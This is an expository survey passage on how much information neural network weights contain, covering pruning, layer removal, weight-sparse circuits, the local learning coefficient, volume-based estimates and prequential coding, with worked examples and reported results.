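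Pruned models may also need more reasoning steps. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports on a pruned model that lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 14 points on the much harder AIME competition problems. Its average reasoning on GSM8K also grew from 386 to 799 tokens, and comparing only file size and accuracy would leave out this extra computation.

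### Whether deep layers can go

Removing whole layers is an attractive way to compress a model because recording which layers are missing takes very few bits. For 20 missing layers out of 80, it takes about 62 bits. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites work in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but a larger effect on math.

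Their own experiments on Llama 3.1 70B help explain the difference. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on what the model computed for later tokens, but these layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the current token. They seem to refine the next prediction without producing intermediate results for later use.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on answers from the original models. A Llama model recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required writing out a solution. Even full fine-tuning on GSM8K training problems raised its GSM8K score from 0.9% to only 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning.

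The damage goes beyond long chains of reasoning. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers near the middle of Llama, the model became much worse at giving the first token of the answer to problems like (7 + 5) − 6. Without layer 23, a Qwen model often failed to close its parentheses when writing code. Summarization was mostly unaffected.

How much the deep layers matter also depends on the architecture. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. The total grows with depth, so later layers change it proportionally less. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports that earlier work traced the redundancy of deep layers to this growth, which the pre-layer normalization design allows. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) tests a different design, in which removing a deeper layer does more damage. In two conventional models with over 70 billion parameters, by contrast,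 the first few layers were the critical ones. Removing one of them raised perplexity above 10,000, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a random pick from more than 10,000 equally likely tokens.

*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) finds that redundancy is concentrated in neighboring layers in some model families, while in others similar layers are spread across the whole depth. The number of layers that one can drop is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because two designs could store the same knowledge but differ greatly in how many layers they can lose.

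### Networks trained to be sparse

Researchers can also make the network simple during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can do a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, and pruned each model until only the parts needed for the task remained. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on code.

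The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. Even if the network had a billion possible connections, listing these nine would take 9 × (30 + 16) = 414 bits, with 30 bits for each position and 16 for each value. This count is slightly too low, because the researchers froze the removed units at their average activity instead of setting them to zero, and a full description would have to include those averages. The count also covers just one narrow choice the model makes, not the whole model.

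Such circuits can reveal how a network works in enough detail to predict its mistakes. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and they found that long lists made the model close nested lists incorrectly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may use a similar method.

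Sparsely trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its ability and made its circuits simpler. But each doubling of the total number of weights adds about one bit to the information needed to record the position of each nonzero weight. When 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, recording the positions takes over 11 bits per nonzero weight.

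In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted". Under their strictest test on new text, the rules held for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

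### What a removal proves

A weight that matters only around certain words will have little effect on the average loss. In the models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, removing a single weight changed the average loss by amounts ranging from more than 10⁻³ to less than 10⁻⁶, where measurement noise dominates. Suppose a weight saves 1 nat on one token in a million and does nothing otherwise. Removing it raises the average loss by 10⁻⁶ nats, which such an experiment could hardly detect, even though the weight may be crucial for that token.

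Under minimum description length, such a weight is worth keeping if it shortens the encoded data by more than the space needed to store it. Storing it takes 16 bits, or about 11 nats, plus the bits needed to record its position. At a saving of 10⁻⁶ nats per token, it makes up for the 16 bits after about 11 million tokens. Keeping it therefore shortens the total code for a trillion tokens of training data but lengthens the code for a short text. A pruning test on a small sample will tend to discard weights like this one.

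Which parts of a network look redundant also depends on the test data. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) used the same simple search to choose seven layers to remove from Qwen3 8B, judging layers by their effect on either predicting web text or answering common-sense questions. Removing the layers chosen using web text raised the model's average perplexity on three sets of text from 15.6 to 25.4. Removing those chosen using common-sense questions raised it to 7,165, because layers that seemed dispensable for answering the questions were needed to predict ordinary text.

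*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads (the units that make up a transformer's attention layers) that were redundant according to a language benchmark. The models did about as well as before on that benchmark, and sometimes better, but they reproduced far fewer memorized passages, so the removed heads had been doing something the benchmark didn't measure.

Removing parts one at a time can mislead, even in a test on all the relevant data. If two heads can each do the same job, removing either one has no effect, so both look useless, but removing both destroys the ability. Kim and colleagues note that the damage from removing two groups of layers does not generally equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Showing that a set of parts is unnecessary requires removing the whole set at once, and the result holds only for the inputs tested.

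## The volume of weights that work equally well

One can also measure the information in weights without compressing them, by finding how far they can move before the network gets worse. A weight that works equally well anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4 can be specified with one decimal digit, while a weight that has to lie between 0.31415 and 0.31416 takes five.

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) credits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber with observing in 1997 that weights in a sharp minimum, a narrow dip in the loss, must be specified with high precision, while weights in a flat minimum need much less. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes a training method that he and Hochreiter built to search for large connected regions of low error.

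### From volume to bits

One weight may be free to vary only while another stays small. Counting digits separately for each weight misses such interactions, but the volume of all the weight settings that work equally well takes them into account.

Suppose the sender and receiver agree on a region of weight space and share a random number generator that draws settings uniformly from it. The sender goes through the draws, finds the first one whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the trained network's loss, and sends its position in the list. If one setting in 1,024 works, the position will be around 1,024, which takes about 10 bits. In general,

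code length ≈ −log₂(V(ε) / V_total)

where V(ε) is the volume of the settings within the tolerance and V_total is the volume of the whole region. As with lossy compression, the receiver gets a network that performs about as well as the original, and an untrained network has a code length close to zero, because nearly every random draw predicts just as badly.

### An example with two weights

Let two weights each range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, which adds 1 bit to the code length.

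Now let the loss be (w₁w₂)². A tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ has this loss, up to a constant factor, if the correct output is always zero. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes. Its area is 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). Because of the square root, halving a small tolerance ε adds about half a bit, and the logarithm makes the increase slightly smaller.

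| Tolerance ε | Bits for w₁² + w₂² | Bits for (w₁w₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 13.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.000001 | 20.3 | 7.0 |

A simpler method would use second derivatives, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It would count ½ for each curved direction and nothing for each flat one. This gives the correct exponent of 1 for w₁² + w₂², and the correct ½ for a loss of w₁² alone. But at the center of the cross, all the second derivatives of (w₁w₂)² are zero, so the method gives 0 instead of ½. It also gives 0 for w₁²w₂⁴, whose exponent is ¼. Both losses rise away from the center, but too slowly at first to affect the second derivatives there.

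Neural networks have the same problem. If the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value, just as in the cross. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the classical volume formula divides by the square root of the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives. A single flat direction makes that determinant zero, so the formula fails.

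### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models in which many weight settings produce the same function. One of its central results is that near a minimum, as ε shrinks toward zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The whole number m is the multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. Halving an already small tolerance costs about λ bits. If the loss curves upward in every direction, λ is half the number of weights, and flat directions make it smaller.

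The LLC also doesn't depend on the choice of parametrization. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. This rescaling changes measures based on curvature, but not the LLC.

However, the LLC is a rate, not a number of bits. Multiplying the loss w₁² + w₂² by a million leaves λ at 1 but adds about 20 bits at every small tolerance, because c becomes a million times smaller.

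The rate matters because more data justifies a tighter tolerance. With n training examples, the total code length for a solution is roughly n × loss + λ log n, where λ is the LLC. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 nats per example and an LLC of 50, while another has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 100. The simpler solution gives the shorter code up to about 55,000 examples, and the more accurate one does after that. Bayesian learning, which gives more probability to weight settings that predict the data better, makes the same trade-off. If two solutions have equal loss, it favors the one with the lower LLC. *Patterning* (2026) uses this principle to influence which algorithm a network learns.

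### A code whose length depends on the LLC

Urdshals and colleagues prove a theorem that connects this theory to minimum description length. They compare a two-part code with an ideal code that uses the true distribution of the data and doesn't have to send a model. The difference in length is called the redundancy. They prove that some two-part code has a redundancy of

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

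on n examples, where O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded with high probability as n grows. Here λ is the learning coefficient of the true distribution, which is the lowest LLC among the weight settings that reproduce it.

In the proof, the sender and receiver first agree on a finite list of distributions. Every distribution the architecture can produce must be within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list. Each listed distribution gets a code whose length is minus the logarithm of the fraction of weight space that produces it to within ε, so distributions that many weight settings produce get short codes. The sender finds the distribution that best fits the data, sends the code for the closest one on the list, and then encodes the data using that listed distribution.

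An error of ε per example adds about nε to the data part, so setting ε proportional to 1/n keeps the added length bounded. A finer list would lengthen the model part without shortening the data part much, while a much coarser one would lengthen the data part by more than it shortens the model part. Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume formula gives the λ log n term.

For a model with d weights and no flat directions, the leading term is (d/2) log n. With a billion weights and a billion examples, this term is about 15 billion bits, nearly as large as the 16 billion bits needed to store the weights at 16-bit precision. A lower λ reduces the term proportionally.

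The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that some setting of the weights reproduces this distribution exactly, and that every setting gives each possible outcome at least some fixed minimum probability. Language doesn't fit these assumptions well. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window (the longest stretch of text the model processes at once) as a single example, which is reasonable for pretraining. But they call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and their framework doesn't yet explain abilities gained through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The theorem also gives no practical way to build the list for a real network, and at any particular n the remainder could be larger than the leading term.

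### Estimating the LLC

Drawing weights at random would almost never find a setting that works, so Lau and colleagues start at the trained weights and take a random walk. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss for a small batch of data, pulls them back toward the starting point, and adds random noise. This procedure is a form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is

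λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

where β sets the strength of the loss relative to the noise. The formula works because an ideal walk visits each setting with probability proportional to e^(−nβ × rise in loss). If the volume grows as ε^λ, the average rise is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ.

Checking the estimates requires networks whose true LLC is known, and there are few of these. The main test case is the deep linear network, a stack of matrices with no nonlinear steps between them. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss has a complicated shape. Aoyagi derived a formula for its learning coefficient in 2024, and Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched this formula in networks with up to 100 million parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists a few other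 solved families, such as mixture models and factor analysis. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for small nonlinear networks, but nobody has an exact value for a large transformer.

When the exact values are unknown, researchers can still check whether the estimates change in the expected direction. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Settings known to discourage overfitting gave lower LLC estimates and higher accuracy on new images, even though most runs reached the same training loss of zero.

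If the walk's steps are too small or too few, it doesn't explore the whole region and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation breaks down. If the walk finds a lower loss than at its starting point, the estimate can even be negative. A strong pull toward the starting point can overwhelm the effect of the loss.

The walk is also not guaranteed to sample correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the standard convergence proofs rely on conditions that deep linear networks violate. They tested five sampling methods on such networks. Each gave accurate averages at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs failed at the step sizes where it was accurate. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. On a small language model, plain SGLD could return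 plausible but wrong values without warning, while RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly when the steps were too large.

### The Pythia experiments

In the Pythia experiments described earlier, Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC with a similar adaptive method at checkpoints from step 2,000 to 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed to become unstable. They also tested changes other than quantization, with the same loss limit of 0.5.

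| Change to the weights | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Quantization, with the range of values chosen to minimize the loss | nearly linear over much of training |
| Quantization, with the range set by the largest weight | same direction, but less linear |
| Factorization | models with a higher LLC mostly compressed less; the 6.9B model leveled off late in training |
| Noise proportional to each weight | models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less noise |
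| Noise of equal size on every weight | no simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | results too irregular to compare |

The researchers suspect that equal-sized noise gave no clear pattern because the size of the weights changes during training.

For the better quantization method, straight lines fit the number of allowed weight values with an R² of at least 0.98, but the fits leave out some checkpoints. The method failed completely on the 14M and 70M models at step 90,000. Other loss tolerances gave similar curves.

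This is weaker evidence than the fits suggest. The estimated LLC rose steadily during training in all but the smallest models, so anything else that rises during training would also correlate with the LLC. Plotting the number of allowed values against the training step gives similar curves. A stronger test would compare models with different LLCs that were trained for the same length of time.

The straight-line fits also don't quite match the theory. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that rounding is safe when a cell of the rounding grid has no more volume than the low-loss region. The number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of allowed values, should then be about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) and rise linearly with the LLC. The reported fits are linear in the number of values itself, although the two relationships can look alike over a narrow range.

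The absolute values are a bigger problem. The LLC estimates are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. For an LLC of 500, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight in the 6.9B model, far below what any rounding scheme uses. The formula leaves out the constant c, which could account for some of the gap, and a tolerance of 0.5 may be too large for a result that applies as the tolerance approaches zero.

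The walk's settings probably also lower the estimates. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 300, whereas Lau and colleagues recommend a pull between 1 and 10. If the loss in some direction is ½hw², that direction adds ½ × 30h/(30h + 300) to the estimate. With h = 1, it adds about 0.05 instead of the correct 0.5, so the estimate mostly counts sharply curved directions. Their walks also had only 100 or 200 steps, compared with at least 10,000 for the deep linear networks. The Pythia estimates may still rank checkpoints of the same model correctly, but they can't be converted into a number of bits.

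### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself at a fixed tolerance. They start at the trained weights and measure how far they can move in a random direction before the network's predictions differ from the original's by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They repeat this in many directions and estimate the volume from the distances. They weight the volume by the distribution from which the starting weights for training are drawn, so the result is the probability of drawing an equivalent network by chance.

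For Pythia 31M, this probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a code length of about 1.2 billion bits. That is nearly 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits each parameter takes up in a 32-bit file, so it must be far longer than the shortest code. The method tends to underestimate the volume because most of it lies along a few rare directions in which the weights can move very far, and a random sample usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often to reduce this error, but they don't know how much of it remains.

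Comparisons between networks are more informative. The estimated volume shrank as Pythia 31M trained, so the code length grew. The researchers also trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, this classifier had a smaller volume than a normally trained one, as expected if it had learned something more complicated. For much of training, though, its volume was larger, perhaps because the conflicting goals slowed its learning.

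When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance, the volume scaled as the tolerance raised to a power of about half the number of parameters, as it would if the networks had no flat directions. This conflicts with the low LLC estimates. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the results differ because they measured changes in the predictions instead of the training loss, and because their weighting limits how much a flat direction can contribute. The sampling may also be responsible. Along a typical random direction, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, which produces this exponent, and only the rare flat directions would lower it.

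### Program length and new kinds of input

The LLC measures complexity relative to an architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a huge random lookup table. The simple function has an LLC of ½, but the lookup table has an LLC of only 1/16, because the model computes the table at w = 0 and w can move far from 0 before w⁸ noticeably changes the output. A low LLC therefore doesn't prove that a short program could compute the same function. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions.

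*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) develops this comparison with source code. If a task needs only 100 bits of a 1,000-bit program, the other 900 can take any value, so at least one in 2¹⁰⁰ of all 1,000-bit programs does the task. Picking programs at random therefore favors simple ones, just as picking weights at random favors functions that leave many weights free.

Bushnaq then derives a bound for Bayesian learning on a neural network that predicts yes-or-no labels one at a time and sees the correct label after each prediction. For any weight setting w* and any tolerance ε, the learner's expected total error over N labels, in bits, is at most

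C + Nε + the total error of w*

where C is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of weight space that agrees with w*. To agree, a setting must give log-probabilities within ε of those of w* for every possible input. The proof keeps only these settings in the learner's average. Each gives the whole sequence of labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does, and together they make up a fraction 2^(−C) of the starting distribution. If C is a million bits, N is ten million and ε is 0.01, the learner does worse than w* by at most 0.11 bits per label on average.

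Unlike the standard results of singular learning theory, this bound doesn't require the inputs to be independent or to come from one distribution. It would still hold if a classifier of animal photos was trained only on outdoor scenes at first and indoor scenes later. However, C will usually be larger than the code length based on the training loss, because agreeing on every possible input is harder than doing well on average on the training data. (The LLC depends only on the data used to measure it.)

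The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so it is less informative about a network that stops learning before the inputs change. If two rules fit outdoor photos equally well but disagree on indoor ones, a learner may make most of its errors just after the photos move indoors and then correct itself using the new labels, which a frozen network can't do. Another limitation is that the bound applies to Bayesian learning, which gradient descent at best approximates. Bushnaq also leaves open how to estimate C for a real network.

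It is also unclear how closely C corresponds to program length. Bushnaq conjectures that learning over programs with limited time and memory can predict about as well as learning over network weights, apart from an added penalty for describing the architecture. This is plausible because a program can simulate a network. The converse is probably false for some architectures, since not all of them can simulate a general-purpose computer. Recurrent networks can, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq hasn't been able to prove the converse even for these transformers. The difficulty is that weights the simulated program doesn't use must not interfere with it, whatever their values.

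In the discussion of *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch of this argument, a commenter objected that the learning coefficient isn't the same as program length. Unused parts of a program do create flat directions, so a short program puts an upper limit on the coefficient, but the network may have a simpler way to do the task than simulating a program. Bushnaq agreed that program length gives only an upper bound, and expected the bound to include a constant factor and a term for building the simulated computer into the weights.

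## Prequential coding: reading information off the loss curve

Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") starts from the training run, whereas pruning, quantization and volume estimates start from finished weights. A sender transmits the training data, compressed with the network that is learning from it, and a receiver uses that data to repeat the training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the principle to A. P. Dawid's 1984 work.

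### The protocol

Suppose the sender has a set of images with their labels, and the receiver has only the images. They agree on an architecture, a learning rule with all its settings, and a random seed, so they start with identical networks. They then repeat three steps:

1. The sender encodes the next batch of labels using the network's current predictions.
2. The receiver, whose network makes the same predictions, decodes the labels.
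3. Both train their networks on that batch.

The total code length is the sum of the network's losses, in bits:

L_preq = Σ −log₂ P_i(z_i)

where z_i is the i-th batch and P_i is the network after training on all the earlier batches. Each batch counts before the network trains on it, so every term is a loss on unseen data.

The sender and receiver start with the same weights and apply the same learning rule to the same data in the same order, so each update gives the same result on both sides. After the last batch, the receiver has the exact trained weights without the sender having transmitted any of them, provided the two computers' arithmetic agrees to the last bit.

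For example, suppose we encode 800 labels in ten classes. The first 100 take log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits each, because the network is still untrained. If the next 100 take 2 bits each, the next 200 take 1.2 and the last 400 take 0.8, the total is 1,092 bits, compared with about 2,660 for the raw labels. Those 1,092 bits encode both the labels and the trained network.

L_preq is therefore a valid upper bound on the code length of the weights, for a receiver who already has everything the two sides agreed on. It is a practical form of the first section's bound on K(w), using the network itself to compress the data. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) points out that a bound on the complexity of the data must also include the complexity of the learning algorithm. Otherwise one could write the dataset into the training program and send nothing. Likewise, if both sides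 start from a pretrained model, the code measures only what the new data adds.

### Variational and prequential codes

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied this code to deep networks. They asked how few bits are needed to send the labels of MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (50,000 small photographs), including any bits needed to describe the network.

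The established method was the variational code. For each weight, the sender chooses a bell curve of acceptable values rather than a single value. A wide curve takes few bits to send, as does a weight in a flat minimum. The total code length is the KL divergence between the chosen curves and a distribution agreed in advance, plus the average number of bits needed to send the labels. Training can minimize this total directly.

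| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| All weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Pruned and quantized weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
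| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The entries marked "over" leave out the bits for the labels. Blier and Ollivier also give a second set of figures for the variational code: 24.1 kilobits and 95.5% accuracy on MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR10.

The prequential code compressed the MNIST labels to 2.1% of their raw size, or about 0.07 bits per label, using a convolutional network that was also the most accurate in the table. Even well-compressed weights took up more space than the labels they were meant to help encode. A network with many parameters can still have a short description, but that description comes from the training run rather than from compressing the weights.

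The variational code's much worse result is odd, since its training minimizes exactly this length. Blier and Ollivier suspect that independent bell curves describe the good weight settings poorly, or that the optimization falls short. They doubt that the distribution agreed in advance is the cause, because several alternatives gave similar results.

The 4.10 kilobits cover only the information from the labels. The receiver has the images from the start, so the weights can hold information about the shapes of pen strokes without adding to the code length. With a language model, the receiver has no such inputs, so every token adds to the code length.

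### Subtracting the data

Most of a prequential code may describe noise. Qiu and colleagues split its expected length into two parts, assuming that each batch is a fresh sample from one source P*:

expected L_preq = entropy of the data + Σ KL(P* ‖ P_i)

The first part is the code length that even a perfect predictor would need, and it keeps growing after the network has stopped learning. The second part is the extra code length caused by the network's imperfect predictions during training.

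To isolate the network's share, researchers subtract the bits that the final network needs for the same data:

prequential estimate = Σ [−log₂ P_i(z_i)] − Σ [−log₂ P_final(z_i)]

In the small example, if the final network needs 0.5 bits per label, the subtraction removes 400 of the 1,092 bits and leaves 692. On a plot of loss against the amount of data seen, the estimate is the area between the curve and the final loss. Blier and Ollivier interpret this area as the information the trained weights contain about the data.

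The subtraction is modeled on the symmetry of information, a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Up to small terms, K(w) = K(data and w) − K(data given w). The estimate replaces both terms on the right with measurable code lengths.

Finzi and colleagues describe two kinds of data that give a small area. The loss never falls on pure noise, and it falls at once and then stays flat on a very simple pattern. A large area requires the loss to keep falling for a long time.

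The choice of data for the final loss also matters. After a single pass over plentiful data, a network does about equally well on old and new examples, but after many passes it may do better on the old ones. The random-label network from the first section can't predict a label better than chance before training on it, so encoding each of its million labels takes about 10 bits or more. After many passes, it predicts them all with almost no loss. Subtracting this final loss on the training labels gives an estimate of at least about 10 million bits, in line with the lower bound on the network's Kolmogorov complexity. Subtracting the loss on fresh labels instead, as excess description length does, leaves memorized labels out of the estimate.

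The protocol is poorly suited to the self-play network. The receiver can generate all the games without help, so the sender has nothing to send, and we are left with the same puzzle as in the first section.

### A worked loss curve

Loss curves often follow a power law over a wide range. Suppose the loss after D tokens is

E + (D/D₀)^−β nats per token

where E is the part that no amount of data removes, and D₀ and β describe how fast the rest shrinks. The area under the shrinking part is D₀^β × D^(1−β) / (1 − β). The rectangle below the final loss, again without E, is D₀^β × D^(1−β). Subtracting gives

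area = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

For β = 0.3, D₀ = 10⁶ and D = 10⁹, the three factors are about 0.43, 63 and 2 million. The area is about 5.4 × 10⁷ nats, or 78 million bits (just under 10 MB).

The estimate doesn't depend on E, so two datasets with very different amounts of noise can give the same estimate. With E = 1.69 nats, the whole prequential code would take about 2.7 billion bits, and the estimate would be 3% of it. Each doubling of the data multiplies the estimate by 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6. The power law can't be right at the start, where it predicts an infinite loss, but this hardly matters because the first thousand tokens contribute only about 11,000 of the estimate's 54 million nats.

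Finzi and colleagues list β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens as the constants fitted to language. With these values, the formula gives about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, which in the fitted law only adds a constant to the loss that cancels, so nothing keeps the estimate below what the weights can physically hold. For a billion-parameter network with a 16-billion-bit weight file, the estimate would be more than five times the size of the file. However, the fitted law describes the final losses of separate runs, not the curve of a single run, and it may not hold for so small a network trained on so much text.

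### Why the estimate is not a code

A receiver can rebuild the weights from the full message of 2.7 billion bits, but no known procedure picks out 78 million of those bits and rebuilds the weights from them.

The estimate also doesn't bound the length of some undiscovered code. It subtracts one upper bound on complexity from another, so the result can be too high or too low. Suppose the prequential code describes the data and weights together in 1,000 bits, and the data take 900 bits given the final network, so the estimate is 100 bits. A better code might describe the data in 500 bits given the weights. If the 1,000 bits can't be improved, the weights contain 500 bits rather than 100.

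Such a gap probably arises when a network makes a single pass over a million random labels. Its loss stays near 10 bits per label throughout, so the estimate is close to zero. But each label still changes the weights slightly, and two different lists of labels will almost certainly produce weights that differ somewhere in their last digits. The exact weights then identify the list, so they contain about 10 million bits of information about it. One may well prefer the estimate of zero, since those digits do nothing useful, but it covers only whatever in the weights improves the predictions, which is less clearly defined than the weights in the file.

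A second objection from Finzi and colleagues is that the symmetry of information puts no limit on how long a program may run. Even if a program as short as the estimate exists, it might take far longer to produce the weights than the original training did.

### What the regret does bound

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reply in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the subtraction does bound something. They call the difference the prequential regret and measure the final loss on the training set.

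Their theorem is easiest to follow for training with a fixed seed, where the data fully determine the weights. Keep the images fixed, redraw all their labels from the true probability of each label given its image, and train again. Over many such draws the trained weights vary, and their entropy H(w | X) is the average number of bits needed to specify which weights came out. The theorem is

expected regret ≥ H(w | X) + average KL(P ‖ Q_preq)

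where P is the true distribution of the labels and Q_preq is the distribution that the prequential code assigns to them. The KL term can't be negative, so the expected regret is an upper bound on H(w | X), which Yang and colleagues call the expected description length of the weights. For training with its own randomness, the theorem first deducts the entropy which that randomness adds.

The proof requires the final network to give the actual training labels at least as much probability as someone would who saw the images and the trained weights and knew how training works. For example, if 1,000 equally likely lists of labels lead to the same weights, that person gives each list a probability of 1/1,000, so the final network's total loss on the training set must be at most about 10 bits. Yang and colleagues note that this condition fails when a network underfits, because its loss is then high,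 and when it memorizes so strongly that the labels can almost be worked out from the weights. They can't check this condition directly for real networks.

At full precision, the weights probably reveal the labels in most training runs, for the reason given above, so the condition may often fail in the strict sense. If training is deterministic, though, the resulting error is limited. The weights are then a function of the images and labels, so for fixed images their entropy can't exceed that of the labels, and the expected L_preq is always at least H(w | X) plus the KL term. The condition is needed only to justify the subtraction, so when it fails, the theorem is off by at most the number of bits subtracted, on average. That number is small for a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly and large for one that underfits.

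A more serious limitation is that the theorem makes the old intuition precise for H(w | X), which can be far smaller than the amount of information the network learned. If every photograph clearly shows a cat or a dog, each has only one possible label, training always gives the same weights, and H(w | X) is zero, even though the network may have learned a great deal about cats and dogs. The corresponding code requires a receiver who already knows the true label probabilities for every image and therefore has little to learn from the network.

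Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee about new data. They draw m + n labeled examples and split them at random into m for training and n for testing. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of test errors stays below a limit that depends on the training errors and on a message length of

log₂(number of possible splits) + 2 × expected regret / δ + log₂(2/δ)

A shorter message gives a lower limit. At 95% confidence, the middle term multiplies the regret by 40.

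The first term makes the guarantee empty, however small the regret. Suppose a network gets every training example right and all n test examples wrong. The probability that a random split puts exactly those n examples in the test set is one divided by the number of possible splits. The guarantee excludes only outcomes with a probability below 2 to the power of minus the message length. Since the message includes the bits for the split, the guarantee never excludes this outcome. The same is true if the network makes some training errors, and for the version of the guarantee that covers randomized training. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, the split alone takes about 39,000 bits.

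### Tests on image classifiers

The experiments are more informative than the guarantee. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks, each on a subset of 15,000 CIFAR10 images, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay and seed. They divided each subset into up to 40 blocks, trained on the first block, encoded the second, trained on both, and so on. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the regret per image had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors.

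An earlier study tested other measures on the same grid of settings. An estimate of the information the weights share with the training data had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. The best of these measures, which combined information in the weights with information in the network's internal activations, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72.

Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and again found correlations of 0.9 or higher. Three networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length. All three were small networks trained with very strong weight decay, and they classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly, so they are among the underfitting cases that the theorem excludes.

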